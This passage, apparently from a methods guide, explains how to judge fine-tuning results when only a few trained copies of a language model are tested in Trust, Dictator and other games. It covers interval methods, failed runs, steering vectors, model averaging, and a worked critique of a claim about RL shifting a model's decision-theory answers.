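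Researchers can also set a minimum effect in advance, such as $1 out of $10, and judge the result mainly by whether it meets that minimum. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* does this where the data have few possible rearrangements, and uses the permutation test only as support. The invented difference of $3.50 is well above a $1 minimum, but its interval extends well below $1.

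### Intervals that are too narrow

The same six numbers give very different 95 percent intervals for the difference between the conditions, depending on the method:

| Method | Interval | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Welch | −$3.80 to $10.80 | Copies in each condition vary normally |
| Shared seed variance | −$1.44 to $8.44 | Both conditions also have the same true spread |
| Seed standard deviation of $1.50 from earlier runs | $1.10 to $5.90 | The earlier spread applies to both conditions |
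| Clustered standard error × 1.96 | $0.65 to $6.35 | There are many copies |
| Bootstrap over copies | $0.17 to $5.67 | The three copies represent all possible copies |

The last three intervals exclude zero, and a paper that reported any of them alone would probably claim an effect.

Clustered standard errors are a common way to handle related measurements. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends them for tests with groups of related questions, such as several about one passage. The calculation adds up how far the scores within each group depart together from the overall mean. Miller found that clustered standard errors could be three times as large as ordinary ones. It is right to treat each trained copy as a group of games, and doing so removes most of the false precision.

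With three copies, the clustered standard error is still too small. When every copy plays the same large number of games, it is almost the same as an SEM whose variance is calculated by dividing by *S* instead of *S* − 1, which makes it about 18 percent too small. Miller's multiplier of 1.96 is also too small for three copies. Together these errors reduce the actual coverage of a condition's 95 percent interval to about 75 percent. Neither error matters in Miller's own examples, which have at least 250 groups.

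The bootstrap draws new samples from the data, with repeats allowed, and measures uncertainty by how much they vary. For the three antisocial copies there are 27 equally likely samples. One contains only the $0.50 copy and another only the $6 copy. Each has a probability of 3.7 percent, more than the 2.5 percent that a 95 percent interval leaves out at each end, so the interval for the mean is $0.50 to $6, the full range of the data. If the distribution is symmetric, all three copies fall on the same side of the true mean a quarter of the time, and the interval then does not contain the mean.

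Drawing millions of bootstrap samples does not help, because they all come from the same three copies. More elaborate versions of the bootstrap have the same problem. In Du's text example, the lower end of the corrected interval was 0.76 points, the same as the gain in the single run that Du lists for comparison.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) tested the bootstrap on agents that play Atari games. They trained 200 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly picked a few of them and checked how often the interval contained the result for all 200. Intervals from ten runs were accurate, while those from three were too narrow. The intervals combined results from 26 games, and the bootstrap drew new samples separately for each game, which works because the researchers trained a separate agent for each one. In most fine-tuning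 studies, one copy of the model plays the Trust Game, the Dictator Game and all the others, so the bootstrap has to keep each copy's scores together, and a study with three runs has only three copies to sample from.

The same failure occurs with groups of test questions. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, chose 40 coding tasks from different numbers of software repositories and bootstrapped over repositories. The 95 percent intervals contained the true score 91 percent of the time with eight repositories, 82 percent with four, 53 percent with two and never with one. Qiu names small-sample corrections, including the CR2 estimator and the wild cluster bootstrap, but notes that they still rely on the few groups in the sample.

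Qiu estimates the variation between groups from earlier data and widens the intervals accordingly. With a single attempt per task, this brought coverage back to 94 or 95 percent. A Trust Game researcher could do the same with the spread among copies from an earlier study, but that spread may not apply to the new copies. If the true standard deviation were $1.50, there would be a less than 2 percent chance of three copies differing as much as the antisocial ones do. The interval of $1.10 to $5.90 in the table is therefore hard to defend.

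### What a hierarchical model adds

A hierarchical model describes the games and the copies together. In a simple version, the amount that copy *j* sends in game *i* is

*y*ᵢⱼ = μ + *u*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ,

where μ is the condition's mean, *u*ⱼ is the copy's distance from that mean and *e*ᵢⱼ is the variation from game to game. The standard deviation of *u* is the square root of the seed variance, and that of *e* is the square root of the within-copy variance.

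The statistical model is most useful when the data are uneven. It can give the right weight to a copy that played fewer games or lost many replies to formatting errors, and it can include different partners or prompts. It cannot make up for having only three copies, and when all copies play equally often and each condition has its own seed variance, its results are close to those from an ordinary analysis of the copies' averages.

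Any gain in precision comes from sharing information between conditions. Assuming that both conditions have the same seed variance lets the model estimate it from all six copies, which narrows the interval to between −$1.44 and $8.44. But the observed variances are 9.25 and 0.25, and a ratio this extreme would occur only about 5 percent of the time if the true variances were equal. A normal distribution for *u* is also doubtful, since it implies that most antisocial copies send around $2.50, and none of the three does.

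A Bayesian version adds prior distributions, which state how likely different values are before the data are seen. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested one for groups of yes-or-no answers in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. If this model is applied to trained copies, each copy has its own probability of trusting, drawn from a beta distribution with mean θ and concentration *d*. The variance of these probabilities between copies is θ(1 − θ)/(*d* + 1). When *d* is small, most copies trust nearly always or nearly never, so the model can describe split outcomes that a normal distribution cannot.

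In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only the Bayesian model's intervals had the right coverage at every sample size. Intervals based on clustered standard errors contained the true value too rarely in small samples. The comparison favours the Bayesian model, because the data were simulated from the same priors that it used. When Bowyer and colleagues changed how they generated the data, the Bayesian intervals were generally no worse than the conventional ones and often still better. With three copies, the prior for *d* strongly influences the answer, so a researcher should report the results under at least two reasonable priors.

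### Split outcomes and unseen failures

No antisocial copy sends close to the group's mean of $2.50, because two send almost nothing and the third plays like a prosocial copy. A report can show this by giving each copy's average and counting how many fall below a threshold. The researcher has to choose the threshold before seeing the results, since it is easy to find one afterwards that favours a particular conclusion. With a threshold of $3, two of the three antisocial copies and none of the three prosocial copies count as distrustful.

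The share of antisocial copies that are distrustful, two in three, is very uncertain. Its exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95 percent interval runs from 9 to 99 percent. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues prefer because exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary, runs from 21 to 94 percent. Fisher's exact test comparing two in three with none in three gives a p-value of 0.40.

Intervals matter even more when nothing has gone wrong. The usual normal formula gives a proportion of zero a standard error of zero, as if three successes proved that failure was impossible. The correct upper limit on the failure rate after *S* copies with no failures is, with one-sided 95 percent confidence,

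1 − 0.05^(1/*S*).

This formula gives the earlier limits of 63 percent for three copies and 26 percent for ten. The data for the prosocial recipe are therefore compatible with more than half of new copies being distrustful. Two-sided exact intervals, which most software reports by default, have upper limits of 71 percent for three copies and 31 percent for ten. One failure among ten copies raises the one-sided limit from 26 to 39 percent.

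Averages that discard extreme runs can hide failures. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarter of the runs, because one unusual score cannot distort it. That is sensible for comparing algorithms across many video games, but with ten copies in one economic game, it would usually remove two from each end. If two of the ten had failed, as two of eight did in Piche and colleagues' Trust-and-Split experiment, the average would include only successes.

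### Several games at once

A researcher who tests five independent outcomes at the 5 percent level has a 23 percent chance of at least one false positive. Holm's correction keeps that chance to at most 5 percent. It compares the smallest of *m* p-values with 0.05/*m*, the next smallest with 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, treats each training seed as one unit and applies this correction within seven families of tests, the largest containing 150 tests.

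With few copies, exact tests cannot produce p-values small enough to remain significant after correction for many tests. The smallest possible p-value with four copies per condition is 0.029, which is too large for even two tests. With five copies it is 0.008, which is small enough for up to six. A small study should therefore name one primary outcome, such as the amount sent in the one-shot Trust Game, and treat the other games as exploratory. *Where Grokking Happens* (2026), a study of models that suddenly begin to generalise late in training, adds the useful rule that secondary outcomes cannot make up for a failed primary test.

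Some researchers don't correct for multiple comparisons because their claim is about the overall pattern. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tests whether a student model picks up traits from a teacher's seemingly unrelated output. It uses five fine-tuning seeds per condition and treats each trait as one replication of a general effect, while warning readers not to take the interval for any single trait as a separate test. This approach is reasonable when researchers train separate students for each trait, but weaker when the same three copies play five games, because a copy that happens to be cautious may send less in all of them.

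Whether each test is one-sided or two-sided also needs checking. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026), a study of simulated trading by AI agents, found that its analysis script had printed one-sided p-values for tests documented as two-sided, and corrected them. It also points out that a sign test assesses whether positive or negative differences are more common, not whether the mean difference is zero. If a method slightly raises trust in nine copies and eliminates it in the tenth, most differences are positive, but the mean difference can be negative.

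### Dropped and failed runs

Leaving out one copy can change the conclusion of a small study. Excluding the antisocial copy that sent $6, on the grounds that it had failed to learn its documents, would increase the difference to $5.25 and lower Welch's p-value from 0.18 to about 0.001. This exclusion would be circular, because the only evidence of failure is the behaviour that the study set out to measure. A fair check needs separate evidence, such as whether the copy can answer questions about the documents, and the researcher has to set the pass mark before looking at the games.

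Even if the check for successful training is fair, results from the copies that pass apply only to training runs that succeed. A researcher should therefore also report the results for all copies and the number that failed in each condition. If antisocial training fails more often than training in the other conditions, comparing only the copies that pass is no longer fair.

If a run produces no result, the rules of the game still limit what its result could have been. If the third antisocial copy had crashed, its average would have been between $0 and $10, so the mean of the three copies would have been between $0.50 and $3.83. If the conclusion holds at both extremes, it does not depend on the missing copy's result.

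Choosing the best checkpoint of each run is a less visible form of selection. Agarwal and colleagues found that some Atari papers reported the highest score during training while others reported the final one. This choice affected the scores more than the real differences between the algorithms did. A fine-tuning study should choose the checkpoint for every copy at a fixed training step or by a rule based on the training loss.

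### Writing up the results

A reader needs to know what each error bar measures. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* gives the standard deviation of its GPT-2 results over five training seeds, which is evidence about new training runs. But its *t* test has nine degrees of freedom, which matches the ten verbs in the experiment rather than the five seeds, so the p-value is evidence about new verbs. A reader could easily mistake it for a test across seeds.

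*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) calculates confidence intervals by resampling the test problems and states that these intervals leave out variation between training seeds. It therefore reports the result for each seed separately, and all 15 combinations of model and seed support the same conclusion.

A results paragraph for the invented study could read:

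> We fine-tuned three copies per condition and report every run we started. The training seed set the adapter's starting values and the data order, and all copies in a condition used the same documents. Antisocial copies sent $0.50, $1.00 and $6.00 on average, and prosocial copies sent $5.50, $6.00 and $6.50. The difference in means was $3.50 (Welch 95% interval −$3.80 to $10.80, p = 0.18; exact permutation p = 0.30, smallest possible value 0.10). Two of the three antisocial copies and none of the prosocial copies sent less than $3, a threshold we fixed before training. These results are compatible with either a large reduction in trust or none. The antisocial copies varied too much for us to estimate the average effect or the share of copies that would become distrustful.

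Alongside the paper, the researcher should publish:

- the average for every copy on every outcome, labelled by condition and training seed, with the number of games and the share of invalid replies;
- the individual game records, so that others can fit a different model;
- what the training seed controlled, what stayed fixed across copies and which copies form pairs;
- every run started, including those that crashed or failed a check, with the reason for each exclusion;
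- the rule for choosing checkpoints, and the prompt, temperature and method for extracting amounts;
- the primary outcome, thresholds and stopping rule, with the date on which the researcher fixed them;
- the type of every error bar, the number of copies behind it and the formula or code that produced it;
- the trained adapters, where their release is safe, so that others can test the same copies in new games.

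## Deciding whether an intervention works reliably

When trained copies of a model score differently in a game, the cause may be training, but it may also be random variation in the answers, a software update, a different opponent or a script that parses replies incorrectly. Researchers should rule out these other causes first because they are easier to test.

### Finding out why copies disagree

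A sensible order of checks is:

1. Test the same copies again with new sampling seeds. If their ranking changes, the first gap was probably chance in the answers.
2. Run every copy on one version of the evaluation software, against the same opponents and with the same simulation seeds.
3. Reword the prompt without changing the rules, and see whether the same copies still send more.
4. Read the raw replies, count how often the script failed to find a move, and find out what it recorded instead.
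5. Attribute only the remaining differences to training.

The fourth check matters because unreadable replies can make two copies that behave the same way look different. Suppose a script records $0 whenever it finds no amount, and both copies send $5 in every readable reply. If 3 percent of one copy's replies are unreadable and 41 percent of the other's, their recorded averages are $4.85 and $2.95. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found failure rates ranging from 3 to 41 percent among three copies of one configuration. They had already written down five conclusions when one additional training run showed how much the copies varied, and they had to drop all five.

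The remaining differences may not come from the training seed alone. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) describes four fine-tuning runs of a model that ranks search results. Three of them used the same seed, but the execution settings also changed between runs, so the reported spread mixes the effects of seed and settings. By contrast, *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats only the last training stage of its full method, from one shared starting point, and warns that the resulting spread leaves out variation from the earlier stages. A study that trains its players in two stages has to repeat both to measure the seed variance of the whole training process.

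### Ten training seeds in Connect Four

In *LocusRL*, Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) ran most of these checks on one disputed result. They used Connect Four, in which two players drop discs into seven columns and the first to line up four wins. It is not an economic game, but its exact rules let researchers find the move that lost a game.

One study fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, in two conditions. In one, the training signal depended only on who won. In the other, it also included scores for individual moves, which another language model had assigned in advance. For each of three training seeds, the study trained one copy per condition, and each copy played 60 games. The copies trained with move scores won 65 of 180 games and the others won 75, a deficit of 5.56 percentage points. A test that treats the games as independent gives a p-value of 0.002.

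The whole deficit came from the first training seed, where the copy trained with move scores won 18 games and the copy trained without them won 28. With the other two seeds, the conditions tied. The ten games behind this gap were move-for-move repeats of one game. Both copies played the same first 18 moves and reached a position with four open columns, two of which won immediately. The copy trained without move scores chose a winning column. The other copy named a full column and used up its three attempts, so the software made a fallback move in column 0, and the copy went on to lose. Counting this game once instead of ten times raises the p-value from 0.002 to 1.

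Luan and colleagues then replayed the recorded games, but made the software win at once whenever it had to supply a move and could do so. This turned 20 losses into wins for the copies trained with move scores and changed nothing for the others. The totals became 85 and 75, so the copies trained with move scores went from ten wins behind to ten ahead. This lead is no better as evidence than the deficit was, because all 20 reversed losses start from the same board position and the extra ten wins come entirely from the second seed.

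For the first seed, the logs also listed different software versions for the tests of the copy with move scores and its partner. No other pair had this mismatch, so the results could not separate the effect of the software from that of training. Luan and colleagues therefore retested the finished copies under equal conditions, with one software version and one schedule of opponents. Across the first three seeds, the copies with move scores won 29 of 60 games and those without won 34, a deficit of 8.3 points, compared with 5.56 in the original tests. Because the retest used two opponents instead of three, the change in the deficit does not show how much the software mattered.

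They also trained seven more pairs of copies and had each copy play 180 games:

| Pair | Wins without move scores | Wins with move scores | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 115 | +15.56 |
| 2 | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| 3 | 84 | 114 | +16.67 |
| 4 | 115 | 85 | −16.67 |
| 5 | 115 | 84 | −17.22 |
| 6 | 115 | 115 | 0 |
| 7 | 85 | 85 | 0 |

The average difference is −0.24 points, with a 95 percent interval from about −13 to +12, so this is not evidence that the move scores have no effect. The individual results fall into two groups, 84 to 87 wins and 114 to 115 wins, and three of the seven copies in each condition are in the higher group. The groups are about 30 wins apart, which is also the number of games each copy played against one opponent from one side of the board. One repeated game could therefore account for the gap, as it did in the first batch.

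The results of copies that shared a training seed are slightly negatively correlated, at about −0.17, so pairing them would not have made this comparison more precise.

Luan and colleagues also found from the logs that training had encouraged moves from lost games, only less strongly than moves from won games, although the description implied that it would discourage them. The copies were learning from a teacher program's moves, so the original experiment compared two ways of imitating the teacher. Luan and colleagues then trained new copies that learned from their own moves, again with three seeds. These won 33 of 60 games with move scores and 39 of 60 without. The differences for the three seeds were −10, −20 and 0 percentage points, so the effect of the scores remains uncertain.

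In a separate experiment, Luan and colleagues found an effect large enough to show with three seeds. They trained a small neural network, not a language model, using move scores from a fixed set of rules. For comparison, they reversed the sign of every score, so that training rewarded moves that were bad under the rules.

| Training seed | Wins in 60, no move scores | Wins in 60, original scores | Wins in 60, reversed scores |
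|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 30 | 1 |
| 2 | 27 | 27 | 1 |
| 3 | 38 | 27 | 3 |

Reversing the scores lowered performance by an average of 54 points compared with using none (95 percent interval about 30 to 79). Three pairs are too few for an exact test to confirm the effect, but the drop was large enough with every seed that chance is an unlikely explanation. The original scores did not help with any seed, so a reward can strongly influence what a model learns without improving its play. In an earlier experiment with five seeds and only five training updates, reversing the scores did no visible harm, so an intervention that seems ineffective may not have had enough training to show its effect.

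Differences between copies can also remain after all these checks. Luan and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of Qwen on a simplified version of Leduc poker, each with a different training seed. To avoid parsing errors, they calculated the model's probability for every legal move and sampled moves from those probabilities. Two copies raised every time they could, 68 times each, and the third never raised in 89 opportunities, a difference that chance in the cards cannot explain.

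The earnings alone would have been harder to interpret. The three copies earned 84, −11 and 51 chips over 60 games each. The small networks trained for comparison earned 80, 18 and 42 on the same schedules, so the second schedule may have been unlucky. Recording each copy's moves as well as its earnings revealed the split in strategy.

### Prompt effects and seed effects

A few words in a prompt can change play as much as a training intervention might. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to divide 100 units in the Dictator Game. It gave away 46.4 percent with a neutral prompt, 49.1 percent with a prompt that described it as generous, and 22.1 percent when a one-word change made that prompt describe it as selfish.

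*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in Trust Games with ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard. Asking the chatbots to play as selfish or unselfish people changed their behaviour more than switching the model or the type of game did. The chatbots' reactions to a partner's earlier moves looked random rather than stable. Ou and colleagues collected 600 to 700 one-shot games for each chatbot and persona, but they requested 30 games at a time, which makes only 20 to 23 requests. Games within a request may resemble one another, so the effective sample may be smaller than the number of games suggests.

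Neither study fine-tuned a model, so neither can show whether prompts matter more than training seeds. To compare the two, a researcher has to test several copies, trained with different seeds, on several prompts. Suppose three copies send $3, $5 and $7 with one prompt. If they send $4, $6 and $8 with a second prompt, the new wording adds a dollar and the copies still differ in the same way. If they send $7, $5 and $3 with the second prompt instead, every copy averages $5 over the two prompts. A researcher who used only the first prompt would have mistaken different reactions to its wording for different levels of trust.

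*Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) has a design that a study of an intervention's reliability could borrow. It tests a wide range of models in the Dictator Game, using several neutral versions of the prompt and varying the system prompt (the standing instruction that comes before a conversation). Neutral versions are the right choice for measuring robustness because a prompt that mentions selfishness changes the task as well as the wording.

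Researchers can also compare an intervention's effect with that of a system prompt. *IDEEA* (2026) compares a method of changing a model's internal activity with two kinds of instruction. The weak instruction tells the model to imagine being, for example, a self-interested person, while the strong one tells it to prioritise maximising its own payoff. The paper treats the strong instruction as an artificial upper bound because it reveals what the test measures. If fine-tuning changes giving by less than the weak instruction does, an ordinary change in the prompt's wording after deployment might hide or cancel the effect.

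### Three claims about reliability

"This intervention works reliably" can mean three things, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | What to repeat | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The method shifts the average | Training, in both conditions | An interval for the difference between the conditions that excludes effects too small to matter |
| The method works in nearly every trained copy | Training, many times | A count of successes and failures, using a definition of success fixed in advance |
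| This finished model behaves well | Games, prompts and partners, with one copy | A low upper limit on its rate of bad moves in the situations it will face |

An intervention can raise the average across copies of a model without working reliably. If three copies in ten send $9 instead of $3 and the rest don't change, the average rises by $1.80, but a company that trains and deploys one copy has a 70% chance of getting no benefit.

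For the second claim, the margin of success can provide evidence beyond the number of successes. In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, all five copies trained to strengthen a grammatical preference did so. Based on that count alone, the method could still fail in up to 45 percent of copies. But the smallest change among the five was 0.66, while the largest among five control copies was 0.06. If the results follow a normal distribution, the next copy's change should fall between about 0.51 and 0.95, which is far from failure.

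This argument works only if all copies vary in the same ordinary way, so it doesn't cover rare breakdowns. *Persuasion Index* (2026) describes fine-tuning the text classifier RoBERTa with ten seeds on each of several datasets. One run identified no positive cases correctly. Three copies picked at random from that set of ten would miss the failure 70 percent of the time. The choice of measure can also hide problems. On one dataset, accuracy hardly varied between copies (0.510 ± 0.022), but the share of positive cases they found varied widely (0.590 ± 0.256).

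The third claim concerns a single fine-tuned copy. If that copy plays 300 independent games without exploiting its partner, its true rate of exploitation is below 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This limit applies only to games like those in the test. The result is weak evidence about longer games or partners who behave differently, and no evidence about another copy trained the same way.

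### Choosing the best copy

Training ten copies, testing them all and keeping the best is a sensible way to get a good model from an unreliable method. If only 30 percent of copies turn out well, the chance that at least one of the ten does is 97 percent. The third claim may then be true of the selected copy, but the second is still false, because 70 percent of copies fail.

The score used to select the best copy is too high, because that copy was probably lucky as well as good. Suppose ten copies are identical and each makes a fair return in 80 percent of games. If each plays 50 games, the best score will be about 89 percent on average, but the copy that earned it will score about 80 percent in a new test.

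When the copies truly differ, part of the winner's lead is real. In the invented Trust Game study, the standard deviation is $1.50 between copies and $3 between games. With nine games per copy, the copy that ranks first out of ten typically appears to send $2.77 more than the average copy, but its true lead is about $1.92. With 100 games per copy, the apparent lead exceeds the true lead by about 9 cents.

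The winning copy may have scored best only because it suits the prompt or partner used in the selection, and playing more games with the same prompt and partner would not reveal this. The fresh test should therefore include prompts and partners that played no part in the selection. If the winner fails and the researcher then tries the second-best copy, and the third, on the same test, that test has also been used for selection, and the final choice needs to be checked on another one.

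An imperfect test also lets some bad copies through. If 30 percent of copies are good, and the test passes all of them along with 10 percent of the bad ones, then about 19 percent of the copies that pass are bad. This share grows as the training method becomes less reliable, so a method that produces mostly good copies is still useful to someone who plans to test every copy before using it.

Training ten copies of a model and keeping the best is itself a method, and a researcher can test its reliability by repeating the whole procedure with ten new copies each time. Five repetitions would take 50 training runs.

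### Interventions on fixed weights

Steering changes how a finished model behaves without retraining it. While the model generates an answer, software adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity:

new activity = old activity + α × steering vector.

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model in the opposite direction.

Zhang and colleagues built such a vector from the generous and selfish prompts in their Dictator Game. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, to select the 2,048 features that differed most between the two prompts, and kept 655 of them for the vector. They then added the vector in other games, using a neutral prompt. In the Trust Game, where the model played the trustor, its average investment rose from 16.4 to 43.2 percent of its money, and fell to 2.8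 percent with the vector reversed.

Two controls make it less likely that the vector just changes the model's numerical answers in general. The vector had almost no effect on the model's numerical answers to three reasoning puzzles. In a related test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the activity of selected features under the generous prompt with values recorded under the selfish one. Doing this for 328 features linked to multi-step reasoning reduced giving by 10.3 points, compared with 0.6 points for a random set of the same size.

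These results have no training-seed variance because every test used the same weights. Running many games is therefore enough to show that this vector changes this model's behaviour. The results could still depend on choices such as which prompts the researchers contrasted to build the vector and how strongly they applied it. Building several vectors from different sets of prompts would show how much those choices matter.

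A vector that works in one fine-tuned copy may not work in another, because fine-tuning can change what a given direction in the internal activity does. To test this, a researcher could apply the original vector to several fine-tuned copies, then build and test a new vector for each copy by the same procedure. If only the new vectors work, the vector has to be rebuilt for each copy. The size of the effect also depends on how each copy behaves without the vector, because a copy that already invests 90 percent of its money can't invest much more.

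Sun and Zhang (2026) show in *Persona Vectors in Games* why a test of an intervention has to measure the model's moves. They steered Qwen 2.5-7B with an altruism vector, and its average gift in the Dictator Game rose from $15 to $55 out of $100. Mild steering in the opposite direction made the model slightly more selfish, but strong steering in that direction raised its offers.

Sun and Zhang also built a vector for forgiveness and tested it in Trust Games where the partner had previously betrayed the model. Another language model rated the steered answers as more forgiving, but the steered model's choices became less forgiving. At high strengths, the model wrote about rebuilding trust carefully and sent only about $30. If Sun and Zhang had relied on the ratings, they would have reported a success.

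### Ways of reducing the spread

Few studies have tested ways to make trained copies more alike, and most of those tests were outside economic games. One method averages the weights of several copies into a single model, often called a model soup. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) tries this on a model that makes each decision in one pass. Two copies trained with different seeds disagreed on 9.5 percent of decisions, while the average of two copies disagreed with each of them on 5.2 percent. The averaged models were about as accurate as the copies they combined, so averaging produced a compromise between the copies without measurably improving accuracy.

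*Project Greenhouse* reports a similar result for its search model. Averaging four runs improved the score by 0.001 on one set of tests and 0.003 on another, which is close to the usual difference between runs.

Neither result shows that averaged models differ less from one another. Testing this would require several averages, each built from a separate group of copies. Five averages of four copies each, for example, would take 20 training runs. The 11 averages in *Altair-Nidhogg* all draw on the same four copies, so similarity among them would be weak evidence.

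Averaging works only if the copies are similar enough. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) finds that averaging separately pretrained models gives close to random performance, while averaging models that continued training from a shared starting point works well. Fine-tuned copies of one base model also share a starting point, so they are more likely to be similar enough. But these studies don't show how the average would play if one copy had learned always to cooperate and another always to defect.

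LoRA copies need extra care. Each adapter contributes a product of two matrices, *BA*, and the average change to the weights for two copies is

½(*B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂).

Averaging the *B* matrices and the *A* matrices separately gives something else:

¼(*B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₁*A*₂ + *B*₂*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂).

The two middle terms combine matrices that never trained together. A researcher should therefore average the products, not the matrices.

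Another option is to keep several copies and let them vote on each move. If a share *p* of all copies would make the good move, a majority of three makes it with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Voting thus raises a success rate of 75 percent to 84 percent, but lowers one of 40 percent to 35 percent. It helps only when most copies already behave well, and it triples the computation per move. When the move is an amount of money, the median of the copies' choices can replace the vote, since one extreme copy cannot change it much.

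More training data may also help, though the *DISCOVER* experiments described earlier are only weak evidence for this. The most relevant evidence for games still comes from Garcia Segura and colleagues, who tuned learning rates and update sizes. A researcher who tries any of these methods should compare the spread before and after on new training seeds, because a few copies can agree by luck.

### A decision procedure applied to one claim

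A 2026 post, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, reports that training Kimi K2.6 in one game changed its answers to philosophical questions. The model played a Prisoner's Dilemma against another instance of itself with the same prompt. A player who cooperates loses one point and the other player gains two.

Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because a player's choice does not cause the twin's. Evidential decision theory can recommend cooperating, because that choice is evidence of what the twin will do. Training compared each sampled answer with the others in its group and reinforced those with above-average payoffs. A defector never scores below the group's average, so training favoured defection.

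After 70 training steps, the model was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory, based on 1,000 samples (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻³⁸). On a benchmark of 130 questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and 2 moved the other way (p ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶). Six questions help to decide what to believe:

1. *Which claim is it?* The post claims to show only that the effect is possible. One trained copy can support that. It cannot support the claim that this training usually has the effect.
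2. *How many training runs were there?* The post reports results from one LoRA run. It also mentions an earlier exploratory run with broadly similar results, but the researchers changed the training games during that run, so it was not a repetition with a new seed.
3. *What do the p-values count?* They count sampled answers and benchmark questions. They are strong evidence that this copy answers differently from the original model. They would be just as small if only one training seed in ten produced the change.
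4. *Could the measurement explain the gap?* Single answers are noisy here. On one benchmark question, the original model chose causal decision theory in 11.8 percent of about 1,000 samples and the trained copy did so in 25.4 percent, so one answer from each would often have shown no change. The large samples and the consistent direction across the benchmark make a measurement error unlikely to explain the whole result.
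5. *Is there a reason to expect the same from another copy?* For defection in the game, there is, because the training rule favours it whatever the seed. The argument does not extend to abstract opinions about decision theory, which the training never scored. That is where copies are most likely to differ.
6. *Which further runs would settle it?* Five new copies with different training seeds would show whether the change is typical. Five control copies, trained on the same prompts but rewarded for the two players' combined payoff, would show whether the reward for defecting caused it. If every copy in the first group favoured causal decision theory more than every control copy did, an exact permutation test would give a p-value of 0.008.

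From this evidence, a reader can be confident that this one checkpoint changed and that a change in stated views can follow such training. It is unknown how often that would happen with other training seeds.
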